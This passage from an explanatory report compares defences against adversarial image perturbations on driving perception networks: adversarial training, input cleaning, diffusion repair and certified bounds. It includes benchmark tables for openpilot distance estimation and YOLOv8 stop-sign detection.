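Finding the inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. For each batch of training pictures, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The developer computes new perturbations for the next batch because the weights have changed.

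This makes training require much more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training round takes about nine times the normal amount when PGD takes ten steps. Their best CIFAR-10 network learned from 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training.

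The record has risen only slightly since then, to 75% as of July 2026. The networks at the top of the public ranking combine adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024). This method removes small variations in a network's features, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. In the paper's test on a smaller network, an adaptive attack reduced the benefit, but a clear improvement remained.

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on normal pictures. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, although part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data.

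A driving detector can lose more of its normal performance to such a defence. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit applied a related method, RobustDet, which adapts the network's filters to each picture. It raised the detector's average precision under attack from 0.18 to 6.2, which was still a failure, and lowered it on clean pictures by a third, from 30.2 to 19.8. They note that better training settings might improve both figures.

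Training can also focus on the moments when an attack is most likely to cause a crash. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a simulated driver against an adversary that learned when to attack and could attack only a limited number of times. The adversary tried only to cause crashes, while the driver had to balance safety with speed. The collision rate under attack was 3.67%, 46% lower than with earlier methods. The driver received 26 numbers describing its own car and the surrounding traffic, so the result doesn't show that the method works with camera pictures.

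### Cleaning the picture

Input cleaning alters each picture before the network processes it, to try to destroy the perturbation. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated spikes but only weakens a change that covers the whole picture. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixels to fewer levels. With 16 levels, 97 and 100 both become 102, so a change of 3 disappears. But 93 becomes 85 and 94 becomes 102, so rounding can turn a change of 1 into a change of 17. Randomisation resizes the picture, pads it or adds noise to it, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the network's input.

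Diffusion purification uses a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. It replaces the fine detail of the received picture, including much of the perturbation, with plausible new detail. Stronger cleaning is more likely to remove the perturbation, but it may also remove or distort a distant car.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it when computing the gradient, or average over many random versions, as Athalye and colleagues did. Some transferred perturbations survive cleaning without these adjustments, as OPS did against a diffusion-based defence.

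### Testing the defences on openpilot and YOLO

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these defences on two tasks, neither of which involved a vehicle reacting to the errors. In the first, openpilot's network estimated the distance to the car ahead in recorded video, and the attacks changed only the part of the picture that showed that car. The second task was detecting stop signs in photographs, using YOLOv8.

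The attacks on openpilot were random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack, the method that Zhou and colleagues had developed for live video. The table gives the average distance error in metres. A positive error means that the car ahead seems farther away than it is, which is the dangerous direction:

| Defence | Noise, 0–20 m | FGSM, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m |
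|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 18.3 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 8.5 |
| Median filter | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 1.7 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 0.9 |
| Randomisation | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −21.3 |
| Training on all four attacks | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion repair | −1.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 8.4 | −3.8 |

The attacks did most damage at close range, where the car ahead fills more of the picture. Randomisation does little to repair the distance estimates, although it seems to work well at that range. Its errors are nearly the same under every attack, and under harmless noise. It makes near cars seem farther away and distant ones much closer, as if the car were no longer clear in the image and the network estimated a middling distance.

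Training on attacked pictures gave the best overall results and added no delay. The paper warns that this training can cause "over-defense" at long range, where the average error reached −43 metres. That figure comes from a single result, under random noise. Under the other three attacks, the same network's errors at that range were less than 2 metres, so the figure may be a misprint or come from a fault in one test.

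More seriously, the training may not have made the network robust at all. Chen, Wang and colleagues prepared the attacked frames in advance and apparently didn't recompute the attacks on the retrained network. Training on random noise alone cut the error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 7.4 metres, although such training hardly protected the classifiers in the original FGSM experiments. The old perturbations may not work against the new weights, in which case an attack computed on the retrained network could be as effective as the first.

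The stop-sign test replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, a method for designing stickers that still work from different distances and angles. Detection is scored out of 100:

| Defence | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Median filter | 94.6 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.2 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Randomisation | 83.0 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 87.4 |
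| Training on all four attacks | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Contrastive learning with FGSM pictures | 80.4 | – | 98.5 | 93.3 |
| Diffusion repair | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 93.7 |

Contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for different versions of the same picture, helped moderately. Diffusion repair worked best against every attack, scoring 99.5 against the query attack SimBA. A median filter worked nearly as well against noise but did almost nothing against RP2.

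Training on all four attacks helped against noise and FGSM but made detection worse under Auto-PGD and RP2. Training on one attack can also make a network more vulnerable to another. Training on RP2 alone lowered the score under FGSM from 72.7 to 40.8.

Auto-PGD is normally much stronger than random noise, yet here it hardly affected the detector. The attack was probably poorly matched to this task or used a smaller budget, so the high scores in that column are weak evidence for any defence.

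Diffusion repair did best on stop signs, but it is too slow to use while driving. It took one to two seconds per image, during which openpilot's camera delivers 20 to 40 frames. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, which is still 40% of the time between frames.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack never proves that a better one would fail too. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the network's answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with different random noise and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

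$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by only about 0.4 steps out of 255, whereas an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can reach an L2 norm of 12.2. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. The car would also have to run the network many times on every frame.

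Other certified methods protect against patches. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit explain that if each feature depends on only a small area of the image, a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features, and the rest can outvote them. That guarantee doesn't cover noise over the whole frame. Similarly, a guarantee for perturbations with a bounded L2 norm doesn't cover the plainly visible stop sign that Peri and Wool inserted into a car's video.
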